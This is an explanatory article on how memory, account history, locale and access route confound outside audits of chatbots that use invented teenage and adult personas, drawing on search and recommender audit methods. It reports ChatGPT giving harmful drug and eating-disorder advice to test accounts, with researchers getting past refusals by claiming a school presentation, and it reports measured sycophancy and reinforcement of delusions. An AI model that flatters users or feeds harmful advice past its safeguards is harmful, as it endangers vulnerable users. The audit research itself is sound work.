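# Memory, account history and locale as confounds in chatbot persona audits

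## What a persona audit claims and what an account adds to the answer

A persona audit tests a deployed chatbot from outside, through accounts or conversations that present an invented user. Providers seldom share their real users' conversations, so researchers, journalists and campaign groups invent users and record the chatbot's answers. For example, for *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies harm on online platforms, registered three ChatGPT accounts to invented 13-year-olds in the United States. It put 20 prepared prompts to each account, on self-harm, eating disorders or drugs, and counted harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts.

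A test account, called a sock puppet in older literature, is an account that an auditor creates for an invented user. Its account state is everything the provider holds about it that can affect an answer: memory, settings, registered age, plan, usage record and assignment to experiments. The auditor chooses some of this, and the rest builds up while the audit runs. A confound is a factor that varies with the persona and could itself produce the observed difference. The term also applies to comparisons over time. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports tests from before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode, and the testers warn that they cannot separate the mode's effect from any change in the underlying model between the two rounds.

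The access route is how a question reaches the model, which can be through the developer API (an interface that lets programs send requests directly), a logged-out web page, or a signed-in app or site. The Center used two routes, and its best-known figure came from the API rather than the teenagers' accounts. Its researchers sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times and judged 638 of the 1,200 responses, or 53%, harmful. Those requests included no registered birth date or other account information about the persona. The only hints of it were in the prompts themselves, some of which mentioned school or parents and one of which gave an age.

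The Center's own short summary, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), mentions the API, but press coverage tended to omit it. Education Week (2025) described 1,200 responses to prompts "from the fake teenager", and the Associated Press report published by CBS News, *ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders to researchers*, said the researchers repeated their inquiries "on a large scale". A reader of either article would take 53% to be the rate at which a 13-year-old's account receives harmful answers.

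### From the message to the reply

When a signed-in user asks ChatGPT whether caffeine pills are safe before an exam, several things happen to the question before an answer appears, and each can change the answer.

The account's plan and settings determine which features are active, and its age category determines which protections apply. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company may base that category on the age on the account, a verified age, or a prediction. The prediction uses signals such as conversation topics, hours of use and how long the account has existed, and it can change over time, so a test account may switch category during an audit.

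Memory gives the chatbot more information about the user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, this information can come from past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. If the user mentioned a heart condition in March, ChatGPT may take it into account when answering a question about caffeine in May.

Locale covers the language and place signals attached to a request: prompt language, interface language, account country, network address and device settings. It can affect the answer directly, for instance by changing which emergency number appears, and indirectly, because providers release features region by region. When OpenAI introduced a new memory system in 2026, paying subscribers in the United States got it first, according to *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Tom's Guide).

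The provider then places its own hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* that a plain API request does not include these instructions. They put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the web interface and the API.

Providers may send different accounts, sessions or requests to different variants of the model named in the menu without disclosing it. They also run split tests, which give different users different versions at the same time. The model may search the web before it answers, and remembered details can shape the search query.

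Filters are programs that check the question or the draft reply and can block or alter it. They depend partly on the account. Common Sense Media describes OpenAI's teen mode as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as safe and unsafe) and interface features, so a birth date entered at sign-up can change both the hidden instructions and the filtering.

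The last factor is random sampling. A language model assigns probabilities to the next pieces of text and draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers even when nothing else changes. Wang, Baumann and colleagues ran each of their questions five times. Two runs of the same question were either both correct or both incorrect 94.8% of the time through the interface and 96.9% through the API. Most of those questions had a fixed right answer, and free-form advice probably varies more.

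An outside auditor can control only some of what shapes a chatbot's answer. Wang, Baumann and colleagues could keep the wording identical, switch off the visible personalisation and disable most tools, but they could only approximate the hidden instructions from public copies. They also could not confirm exactly which model version had answered, and they call this a central limitation.

The Center's comparison of its two routes has the same limits. Through the API, 36 of the 60 prompts produced a harmful response at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 45 in the accounts, even though the API had many more chances per prompt. The Center suspects that additional parameters or hidden instructions in the ChatGPT interface caused the difference. That may be right, but its researchers also used the accounts differently. In the accounts, they held long conversations, took up the model's suggestions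 and met refusals with pretexts such as a school presentation, whereas the API runs repeated the listed prompts. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and the counts are not enough to separate their effects.

### What the answers can support

An audit may claim that a behaviour can occur (an existence claim), that it occurs with a certain frequency among real users (a rate claim), or that one kind of user gets different treatment from another (a comparison claim). The same answers can be good evidence for one of these claims and poor evidence for the others.

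In an invented audit, an auditor opens a new account with no earlier conversations for Maya, aged 13, and asks 20 health questions, including the one about caffeine pills. For Ruth, aged 40, she reuses an account from an earlier project, with months of chats about marathon training in its memory, and asks the same questions a week later. She uses both accounts from her office in London. Maya's account gets unsafe advice on eight questions and Ruth's on three.

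| Circumstance | Existence: a 13-year-old's account can get unsafe advice | Rate: 13-year-olds get unsafe advice 40% of the time | Comparison: 13-year-olds get worse advice than adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's account has a remembered history and Maya's has none | Stands | Damaged: many real 13-year-olds have a history | Damaged: memory differs along with age |
| The provider updates the model between the two rounds | Stands, for the date of the transcript | Describes the old version only | Damaged: the version differs along with age |
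| The auditor wrote the 20 questions herself | Stands | Damaged: real users ask other things | Stands, for these questions |
| Both accounts connect from London | Stands | Damaged: other places may differ | Stands, for London |
| Each question gets one answer | Stands | Weakened: a second round might give five or eleven | Weakened: part of the gap may be chance |

Because the London connection and the question list are the same for both accounts, they don't confound the comparison. They do undermine the rate, which has to hold for people who live elsewhere and ask other questions. Matching two accounts perfectly therefore greatly strengthens the comparison claim but may do nothing for the rate claim.

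Any one of Maya's eight transcripts is enough to support the existence claim. The Center's audit is strongest on this claim because its researchers kept screen recordings, and Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of the interactions. Language models' responses are inherently random, as the AP report notes, but this does not weaken the finding, because the account still received the harmful answer. An existence claim does depend on the access route. A harmful response from the API does not establish that the app would have delivered it, because the app may have filters that the API lacks. A clean result does not establish that a behaviour never occurs. If it occurs once in every 20 attempts on average, an auditor who tries 20 times has about a 36% chance of never seeing it (0.95²⁰).

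Rates are much more fragile, as the Center's own numbers show. If 36 of the 60 prompts produced at least one harmful response, the other 24 produced none in 480 attempts, and all 638 harmful responses came from the remaining 720 attempts, a rate of 89%. So most prompts produced harmful responses either nearly always or never, and the overall rate of 53% depends mainly on how many of each kind the researchers put on the list. A different but equally reasonable list could have given 30% or 70%. The 53% describes those 60 prompts on that model, and estimating a rate among teenagers would require knowing what teenagers ask.

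An auditor would also need to know what users' accounts add to the answers. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States paste fixed questions into their own signed-in accounts, then compared the answers with repeated API calls to models of the same name. When the models were asked to recommend companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API responses and 35% of those from real accounts, and Patagonia in 91% and 37%. The paper attributes the difference to personalisation, but its design does not isolate that cause, since hidden instructions and other parts of the product also differ between an API call and a signed-in session. The cause matters little for a claim about rates, because an auditor who used the API to estimate how often users see Tesla recommended would have overestimated it by a factor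 of more than two.

An audit can end up making claims that depend on a comparison it didn't run. The AP report says that when researchers asked about alcohol from a 13-year-old's account, ChatGPT "did not appear to take any notice" of the date of birth. This implies that an adult's account would have received much the same answers, but the Center had no adult account. Its transcripts show that whatever protections were in place did not prevent the harmful answers. Finding out whether the birth date made some smaller difference would have required a second account, identical except for an adult's birth date.

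### The same factor as confound and as treatment

Not every audit should remove the effects of memory, locale or account history. When the auditor compares Maya with Ruth, memory is a confound, and she should keep it the same for both. If she instead wants to know how memory affects the answers, memory becomes the treatment, which she varies on purpose. She would then open two accounts for 13-year-olds, give one a planned history of conversations, leave the other empty and keep everything else the same, including the settings.

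Wang, Baumann and colleagues turned off memory and chat history and used a clean browser for each trial so that personalisation wouldn't interfere with their comparison of access routes. In one part of their study, Wang, Ho and Koyejo instead added real users' old conversations, or a short profile of an invented user, before each question and measured how much the answers changed.

Some cases are harder to classify. Teenagers' chats differ from adults' chats, so their accounts hold different memories, and ChatGPT also uses the topics and hours of use to predict age. An auditor who wants to know what a birth date does on its own should keep those histories equal or empty. But if she wants to compare what teenagers and adults receive, the different histories are part of the answer, and emptying both accounts would remove some of the difference she set out to measure. Both questions are sensible,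 but they need different accounts, so a report is hard to interpret if it doesn't state which one the auditor asked.

Before opening any account, the auditor must say which users the result is meant to describe. "Teenagers" is too vague. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets the aim of simulating how young people actually use a product, but that leaves open their age, country, language and plan, whether they sign in, and how long they have used the assistant. The choice of population determines most of the set-up. An auditor making a claim about new users needs fresh accounts, while one making a claim about all teenage users needs several kinds of account and a way to weight the results to the population.

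The Center's three accounts represent a fairly narrow group of users. They were on the free plan with default settings, except for one control over the use of chats for training. The researchers timed each harmful answer from registration, and the last came at 72 minutes. The transcripts are therefore evidence about a 13-year-old in the United States who has just signed up. Another 13-year-old may have talked to ChatGPT every evening for a year, and an auditor who wants to describe that child needs an account with a similar history.

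## What search and recommender audits teach, and where chatbots differ

Researchers were auditing websites with invented users years before chatbots had memory features. Like chatbots, search engines, online shops and video platforms adapt to each user, and their owners disclose little about how. Auditors of these services developed ways to make results from different accounts comparable, and chatbot auditors can borrow many of them. But some of these methods work only because search results come as a list, or because an earlier query stops affecting later results within minutes.

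### Measuring personalisation in web search

In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) tested how much Google and Bing changed their results from user to user, and which facts about a user caused the changes. Several later auditors copied their procedure. They collected their data in 2012 and 2013, when critics were warning of "filter bubbles", in which a search engine hides pages that it predicts a user will not want.

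Each test varied one feature. For gender, the researchers opened four Google accounts and registered one as male, one as "other" and two as female. All four searched for the same 120 terms every day for 30 days. The two female accounts were identically set up, or twin, accounts, so any difference between their results had a cause other than gender. That difference is the noise floor. The male account's results counted as personalised only if they differed from the first female account's by more than the noise floor.

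Twin accounts can receive different results because a search engine's index changes constantly, its data centres hold slightly different copies, and its owner runs split tests. Hannák and colleagues therefore made every account send each query at the same moment, to one fixed server address, from the same small block of network addresses. They waited 11 minutes between queries. They used the ordinary search page because earlier research had found that a search engine's API sometimes returned different results.

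The researchers compared two pages of results using the Jaccard index, which is the number of links that appear on both pages divided by the number that appear on either. It is 1 for pages with the same links and 0 for pages with none in common. Two pages of ten links that share nine score 9/11, or 0.82. The researchers also compared the order of the links, using Kendall's tau.

The researchers first measured how much personalisation real users received. They paid 200 Google users and 100 Bing users to run 80 searches from their own accounts through the researchers' proxy server. Each time a participant searched, two fresh accounts sent the same query, and the difference between those two accounts' results gave the noise floor. Above that floor, 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing were personalised. Links near the top of the page changed less than those further down. On Google, searches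 about companies and politics changed most, while factual and health questions such as "what is gout" changed least.

They then used invented accounts to look for the cause, varying the browser, operating system, age (from 15 to 65), gender, network location, login state and past activity. Only login state and location had a measurable effect. Logging in changed the order of Google's results. Results for accounts that connected from different US states had an average Jaccard index of 0.91 on Google and 0.87 on Bing. The Google figure is equivalent to replacing one of the ten links on every second page.

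Past activity had no measurable effect either. On each search engine, 20 accounts spent 30 days searching for terms typical of a demographic group before running the test queries. Other accounts also clicked on the results, or visited websites on which Google could track them. In the most extreme version, ten accounts on each engine ran 24 news searches a day and always clicked on one assigned site, such as Fox News, but that site did not rise in their results.

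Real users received personalised results, while accounts with invented histories did not. Hannák and colleagues inspected the most personalised Google results and found that most of the differences concerned location, even though every request had reached Google from the same proxy address. Google had presumably learned where the participants lived from their accounts or earlier use. A fixed network address therefore controls for location only if the account holds no other information about where its user lives. The lack of personalisation for invented histories also does not show that real histories have no effect. Hannák and colleagues note that their method can detect personalisation but cannot establish its absence.

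### Waiting out the previous query

The 11-minute wait deals with carry-over, the influence of one test question on the answer to a later one. When Hannák and colleagues searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then immediately for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, the results for the second search included some about the chain's shops in Hawaii. To find out how long this effect lasts, they compared two browsers using pairs of search terms. One browser searched for the first term, waited, and searched for the second, while the other searched only for the second. When the wait was under ten minutes, the browsers shared an average of seven out of ten results for the second term. After ten minutes the effect disappeared. Bing and DuckDuckGo, a search engine whose owner claims not to track users, showed no carry-over.

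With an 11-minute wait between queries, 120 queries take 22 hours. That interval is specific to Google in autumn 2012, but later auditors adopted it as a rule. Hoang, Spognardi and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization*, used it on Google, together with simultaneous queries and a single network address. Hussein and Eldardiry (2020), in *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces*, took Google's 11 minutes as a benchmark for Amazon and waited 20, so each round of 29 queries took more than nine hours. They did not measure whether Amazon's search had any carry-over, so the wait may have been unnecessary.

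Vincent, Johnson and colleagues (2019) departed from the rule in *Measuring the Importance of User-Generated Content to Search Engines*. To measure how often Google's results include Wikipedia, they sent queries one after another from simulated locations, pausing for one minute between them to avoid overloading Google. Their results varied by location about as much as those of an earlier study that had sent each query from all locations at once, and they took this as support for the shortcut. This check is reasonable for location, but it could not have revealed carry-over that affected every location alike.

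*Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube's recommendations in Kyrgyzstan, avoided the question of timing by running each simulated user in an isolated browser and using it only once.

### Giving an account a history

Search results seem to have depended little on an account's history. Hoang and colleagues trained Google accounts by searching for the players, coaches and sponsors of AC Milan or Inter Milan, two Italian football clubs, and then used those accounts to search for vague terms such as "next match". Six of 25 test queries gave different results, but the differences were unrelated to either club.

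Recommendations, which a site offers without a query, can be much more sensitive to account history than search results are. Hussein and Eldardiry tested both on Amazon. For 14 days, 12 accounts each browsed products, added them to a wish list or added them to the cart. Each account handled products that promoted vaccine misinformation, opposed it or took no side, or a mix of all three. A thirteenth account only searched. The histories made no significant difference to search results, but accounts that had handled products promoting misinformation received more recommendations for such products on the homepage. Opening the product pages was enough to affect the homepage, and adding products to the cart did not have a significantly greater effect. Each combination of activity and product type had only one account, so the study cannot show how much the homepages of two accounts with identical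 histories would have differed.

Training can also fail without the auditor noticing. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes an audit that used 25 accounts for users aged 22 to 25. In a pilot, the accounts passively watched election videos. The researchers then switched to searching for partisan channels and watching ten videos from each, which they expected to send a stronger signal. Each partisan account watched 50 videos a day for three days. The researchers then checked whether its recommended videos had the intended political leaning, and extended the training by up to two days if they did not. Such a check helps an auditor distinguish a history that had no effect from one that the platform never registered. The check would be circular if recommended videos were also the audit's result, but this audit studied comments.

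An auditor can also avoid simulating behaviour almost entirely. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) describes 120 accounts on X, in four groups of 30 that differed politically only in whom they followed. One group followed nobody, and the others followed left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced sets of accounts. None of the 120 accounts interacted with posts. This makes the difference between the groups easy to state, but it also makes the accounts unlike most users, who react to at least some posts.

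Researchers disagree about whether YouTube's recommendations lead viewers towards extreme videos, and part of the disagreement is about method. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) describes an earlier audit with untrained accounts, which found that about 5% of recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels. However, an account without a watch history is not subject to the loop in which viewing shapes recommendations and recommendations shape further viewing. Real users are subject to it, but they also choose videos for their own reasons, so their viewing records cannot show how much YouTube contributed. The paper proposes trained accounts as a middle ground.

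*Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) argues that trained histories are too simple to resemble those of real people, and instead runs a fixed set of videos and searches through real users' YouTube accounts. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) lists the drawbacks of using real users. Auditors cannot isolate them from other influences, have trouble keeping them active, and must protect their privacy.

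The same paper cites an earlier finding that demographics and location within the United States affected YouTube's personalisation only after an account had built up some watch history. An auditor who compared fresh accounts would have seen no effect and might have wrongly concluded that YouTube's system did not use demographics.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) offers a way to separate the user's choices from the platform's. In a learning phase, several automated accounts, or bots, watch the same sequence of videos, so YouTube has the same evidence about the preferences of each. One bot then continues to follow the user's choices, while the "counterfactual" bots follow fixed rules. The researchers measure how partisan the watched videos are and subtract:

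*user's preference = partisanship with the user's choices − partisanship under the rule*

If the first bot's videos scored 0.6 on a partisanship scale and the rule-following bots' videos scored 0.4, the user's preferences would account for the 0.2 difference. The remaining 0.4 would come from YouTube's recommendations to someone with that history who expresses no further preference.

### Language models as test users

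In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran invented users on X for 24 days, starting on the day of the November 2024 US presidential election. OpenAI's GPT-4o, instead of a script, decided how each user reacted to every post.

The researchers drew 14 personas from population data. Age followed census shares, adjusted for platform use in each age group. Larger cities were more likely to be drawn, and education depended on the persona's age, gender and race. For political outlook, the researchers used the Pew Research Center's nine survey-based types of American, with probabilities that matched the persona's age and gender. But 14 draws are too few to reproduce a population. Four of the personas belonged to the Outsider Left, a type that makes up 10% of the public, and none belonged to the politically disengaged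 Stressed Sideliners, who make up 15%.

For every post on the screen, software sent GPT-4o a short prompt based on the account's persona, the text of the post and its counts of likes, reposts and replies. The model chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Every account had eight sessions of about ten minutes a day. Half were in the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and half were in the "Following" feed, which shows the newest posts first.

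X had no access to the prompt, only to an account's birth date, display name and network address. The researchers could therefore change one of these and leave the behaviour alone. They write the effect of such a change as

Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

where π is the behaviour that the prompt produces, S is what the platform can see about the user, and Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts. E stands for the average over all the histories that could arise. If an auditor simply compares younger users with older ones, π changes along with S, and the result mixes the platform's response to age with its response to what older people do. Chatbot audits have the same problem when teenagers' and adults' accounts hold different conversations.

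The share of toxic posts was 39% higher in the For You feed than in the Following feed, and the share of right-leaning posts was 23% higher. Toxic posts increased by 80% for left-leaning personas, but there was no significant change for right-leaning personas. Changing the birth date, the gender suggested by the name, or the location had little effect on average. Only two of 18 estimates were significant at the 5% level, and neither was after correcting for the number of tests. Within individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice the number expected by chance, and joint tests found effects for all six outcomes. The same change apparently moved the results in different directions for different personas. An audit with a single persona could therefore find an effect that does not hold for others, and averaging over many personas could hide such effects.

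The abstract lists 1,120 accounts, but according to an appendix, that was the planned number and only 826 ran, because the others failed verification at sign-up.

The checks on realism mostly compared the agents with one another. Across conditions, the agents reacted to similar shares of posts (62.5% to 63.7%), and accounts stayed active for about the same length of time. These checks support the comparisons between conditions, but the paper does not compare the agents' behaviour with that of real users. Some of their behaviour looks unusual, such as opening the replies on 57% of posts and following an author only 13 times in 243,259 decisions. GPT-4o also judged each post separately, with no record of earlier posts or actions, so an agent could not lose interest in a subject after seeing many posts about it.

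Morosini and colleagues argue that their comparisons do not require agents to imitate real users faithfully, because if every copy of a persona behaves the same way, a bias that adds the same amount to both conditions disappears when one is subtracted from the other. They accept that unrealistic behaviour could still distort the measured difference between the feeds. But their own results give reason to doubt that the bias always cancels. If X's response to a birth date depends on how the account behaves, agents that behave oddly may get a response that real users never do. All the accounts were also new, and X may weigh a profile differently once it has more data about the user.

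### Applying these methods to an assistant with memory

Simultaneous queries work on chatbots for the same reason as on Google. If Maya's and Ruth's accounts ask about caffeine pills in the same minute, the model is unlikely to be updated between the two answers. Auditors can also vary one feature at a time, as they do with search engines. They still need twin accounts because split tests can affect simultaneous questions too, and they will usually need more than one pair because every answer is partly random. A shared network address also helps, but memory can undermine it, much as the participants' accounts undermined Hannák and colleagues' proxy. If an assistant has stored that Ruth lives in Leeds, it may recommend clinics there even when she connects from London.

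Waiting between questions does not solve carry-over if the assistant has cross-session memory, which brings information from earlier conversations into new ones. Suppose an auditor uses Maya's account to ask about caffeine pills on Monday and about trouble sleeping a week later. The second answer may take the pills into account, and a longer gap would not necessarily prevent this. A longer gap could even make carry-over more likely if the product adds past conversations to memory only after a delay.

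Asking the questions in the same order in both accounts at least gives both the same question history. But the comparison then applies to that sequence, and the auditor still does not know how either account would have answered the eighth question on its own. She could instead follow *Empire Amplifier* and use each account for one question. Twenty questions for two personas would take 40 accounts, or 80 with a twin for each, and about a quarter of Morosini and colleagues' planned accounts never got past sign-up. Turning memory off or using temporary chats would require fewer accounts, provided the setting works as described.

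Hannák and colleagues' two-browser test can be adapted to check whether one chatbot conversation affects the next. One account asks question A and then, in a new conversation, question B, while a matched account asks only B. If the answers to B differ by more than the noise floor across several such pairs, something from A has carried over. By repeating the test with different delays and settings, the auditor can measure carry-over in the product she is auditing instead of relying on a figure from Google.

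Chatbot answers are harder to compare than search results. In one of Hannák and colleagues' tests, two identically configured browsers received almost the same links, with an average Jaccard index of 0.998. Two identical chatbot accounts will rarely produce the same paragraph, so a word-by-word comparison would find differences between almost any two answers. The auditor has to decide which property of an answer matters, such as whether it gives a dose or suggests speaking to a doctor, and score several answers to each question for that property. If the answers contain lists, such as recommended companies, the auditor can extract the names and still use the Jaccard index.

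Recommender auditors already score content in this way. For the Amazon study, three people worked out labelling rules on a sample of 100 products, and one of them then labelled all 8,566. Morosini and colleagues used a language model to label political and polarising posts and validated it on 200 hand-labelled posts. Scoring adds errors, and in a persona audit these can correlate with the persona. If Maya's answers mention school, the scorer can guess that she is a child and may judge the advice she gets more harshly than the same advice given to Ruth.

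Account training is the step that differs most between recommender and chatbot audits. An auditor of YouTube chooses the videos, so she can give two accounts identical histories, as the counterfactual-bot design requires. In a chatbot conversation, she controls only the user's side. She can send two accounts the same ten messages about marathon training, but the assistant's replies will differ, and so will the accounts' histories. One reply may recommend caffeine before a race and the other may advise against it, and either could affect what the assistant later retrieves or remembers.

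The auditor could send a fixed script regardless of the replies, which keeps the user's side constant but produces a Maya who never answers the assistant's questions. Or she could have a language model play Maya and respond to the assistant, which would make the conversations more natural but the histories would diverge further. Morosini and colleagues' formula averages over the histories that one kind of behaviour can produce, which suggests that the auditor should repeat the whole process in several accounts, from the first training message to the test question. If she asks the test question 50 times in one seeded account (a test account with a planned history), she learns how much the answers vary after that one history but nothing about the other histories that could have developed.

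A language-model agent also reveals more about its persona in a chat, where it writes every message, than on X, where it chose among four actions. An agent told to be a 13-year-old may mention homework or write like a child. If the auditor then gives the same agent an account with an adult's birth date, as Morosini and colleagues' design requires, its messages will still sound like a child's. OpenAI's age prediction might then classify both accounts as teenagers'. The auditor would find no difference between them and could wrongly conclude that the birth date has no effect on the answers adults receive.

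## Choosing the access route: API, logged-out page or signed-in account

A birth date can affect the answers Maya gets only if she has an account. If the auditor sends Maya's questions through the API or the logged-out page, the only signs of her age are in the questions. The access route therefore determines which personas an auditor can test and how closely the answers match what users see.

### What each route gives the auditor

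| | API | Logged-out page | Signed-in account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor chooses | Model name, instructions, sampling settings, tools, any earlier messages | Browser, connection, language | Plan, registered age, settings, history, and often the model |
| What stays hidden | Filters and servers behind the model name | Hidden instructions, exact model version | Hidden instructions, exact model version, experiment assignment |
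| Users it resembles | Developers and customers of the products they build | Visitors without an account | Users with the same plan, age and history |
| Safeguards | No app instructions and no account-based protections | The page's instructions and filters, but no registered age | The app's full set, including age-based protections |

The API gives the auditor the most control. Each request contains only the text she puts in it, so one question cannot affect the next, and she can afford to send thousands. But the API leaves out much of the product around the model. For example, OpenAI has said that ChatGPT may move sensitive conversations to a different model, such as one that reasons at length before answering. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found no indication that API requests are also rerouted in this way.

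Some API model names refer to a dated version, such as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", which makes a test easier to repeat. Others refer to whatever version is current, and Kirgis and colleagues found that one of these behaved very differently after two months.

Logged-out visitors get the provider's own page, with its hidden instructions and usually its web search, but they have no account in which the provider could store memories or a birth date. The auditor may not learn which model she is testing. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) tested the logged-out pages of ChatGPT and Gemini from the Netherlands. Gemini's page named its default model, gemini-3.5-flash-lite. ChatGPT's page didn't name a model, and the researchers could not verify the name ChatGPT gave when asked, gpt-5.6-luna. Both pages searched the web without being told to, and about 79% of the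 answers on each displayed at least one source.

An Associated Press report published by CBS News in August 2025 described guest access to ChatGPT as limited and said that it did not require users to give their age. Providers can change any of these conditions, so on the day of the test an auditor should check whether the chatbot answers logged-out visitors and record the model name, message limits and any request for an age.

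A signed-in account is the only route with a registered age, cross-session memory and a subscription plan, so it is the closest to how regular users experience the product. It is also the slowest. Wang and colleagues logged in to each account by hand and sent at most 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid triggering the providers' defences against automated use. Their software had to type the questions because one chatbot turned long pasted text into a file attachment. They also warn that providers' terms may restrict such automation.

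### The same questions through the app and the API

Wang and colleagues at Stanford ran the broadest comparison of the two routes between March and May 2026. They tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini on nine benchmarks, which are standard question sets with fixed scoring rules. Six of the benchmarks cover general knowledge and reasoning, and the team cut these from 28,659 questions to 858 because testing through the app takes so long. The other three cover expert facts, social bias and sycophancy, which is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

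The researchers sent each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other, with memory off and a new browser profile for each of five runs. They also disabled tools such as web search in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's search can't be turned off, so every Gemini question on both routes included a request not to use it.

Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). Test-retest agreement, the consistency between repeated runs, was 2.1 points higher through the API. All seven systems scored lower in the app, by 1.9 to 4.6 points.

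The results for individual benchmarks varied much more. Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, 42 showed a statistically significant difference, and in two of these, both with GPT 5.3 Instant, the app scored higher. The route could also change which system scored higher. On the social bias benchmark, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%).

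The sycophancy benchmark comes closest to the advice that many persona audits study, and it produced the largest average gap, 11.9 points, compared with an average of about 2.4 across the other eight benchmarks. The sycophancy benchmark uses posts from a Reddit forum in which people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Each of the 100 posts has a counterpart that tells the story from the other side, so the person asking is in the wrong. A model is sycophantic if it assures both people that they did nothing wrong. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model avoided this, so a higher score is better. The middle column shows the scores when the researchers added circulated copies of the providers' hidden instructions to the API requests, which they could do for five of the systems.

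| System | API | API with copied instructions | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6 | 56.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.6 | – | 44.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 86.6 | – | 78.8 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both people in 27% of pairs through the API and 56% through the app. An auditor who used only the API would have found about half the sycophancy that app users could encounter.

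Adding copies of the app's instructions to API requests did not reliably close the gap between the API and the app. The copies brought GPT 5.4 Thinking to within about two points of the app but moved GPT 5.3 Instant and Claude Opus 4.6 further away from it. Across all nine benchmarks, they made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's but reduced the average accuracy gap by only 0.1 points, which was not significant. The copies may be incomplete or out of date, so the genuine instructions might have worked better.

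Wang and colleagues also varied how randomly the model chose its words and how much it reasoned before answering. Accuracy changed significantly in none of the eight randomness tests and only one of the eight reasoning tests. The tests used only the social bias benchmark and one about completing everyday scenarios, not the sycophancy benchmark, so they provide little evidence about whether these settings could explain the largest gap.

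### Checks on accounts and requests

If a provider serves different versions to different accounts, a gap between the app and the API could depend on which accounts the researchers opened. Wang and colleagues checked this by putting the 200 social bias questions to three accounts per provider, three times each. For Claude and Gemini, the accounts' scores were within about one point of each other. The three ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%.

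The 3.2-point ChatGPT difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but it is nearly as large as the average gap between the API and the app. The test was probably not very sensitive, because it treated the answers as unrelated even though all three accounts had answered the same questions. A question-by-question comparison would have been more likely to detect a real difference. The result is a reason to use several accounts per persona, since an auditor with one account each for Maya and Ruth could mistake a gap of this size for an effect of age.

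In a second check, the researchers tested whether earlier questions in a conversation affected later answers. The paper describes its main runs inconsistently. According to the main text, every question started a new chat, but according to an appendix, the social bias questions followed one another in a single session, so later questions arrived with conversation history. The researchers repeated that benchmark on two systems with a new conversation for each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.1% instead of 84.0%, and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.7% instead of 93.9%. The history made little difference for these multiple-choice questions, but it could matter more for advice, where one question often gives context for the next.

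All of the ChatGPT accounts were on the Enterprise plan, which OpenAI sells to organisations, and the Claude and Gemini accounts were on paid individual plans. Wang and colleagues note that providers may route users of other plans differently. Few 13-year-olds use ChatGPT Enterprise, and most users leave memory and search on. An auditor therefore can't estimate what a teenager would see in the app by subtracting 3.4 points from the API result.

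### Longer conversations

Benchmarks use single questions, but harmful exchanges often develop over many messages. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusional or conspiratorial thinking during a long conversation. They opened each conversation with one of 14 messages from an earlier benchmark, SpiralBench. In one message, the user feels that everyday noises are answering his thoughts. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting user for 20 turns. The researchers ran every opening with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the app and the API, for 56 conversations in all.

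For the app, the researchers opened new accounts on ChatGPT's paid Plus plan and used temporary chats so that one conversation would not influence the next. For the API, they chose the two models OpenAI offers as equivalents of those in ChatGPT. Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The scores below are average totals per reply, with standard errors in brackets.

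| | Harmful behaviours | Helpful behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| ChatGPT-4o, app | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| ChatGPT-5, app | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

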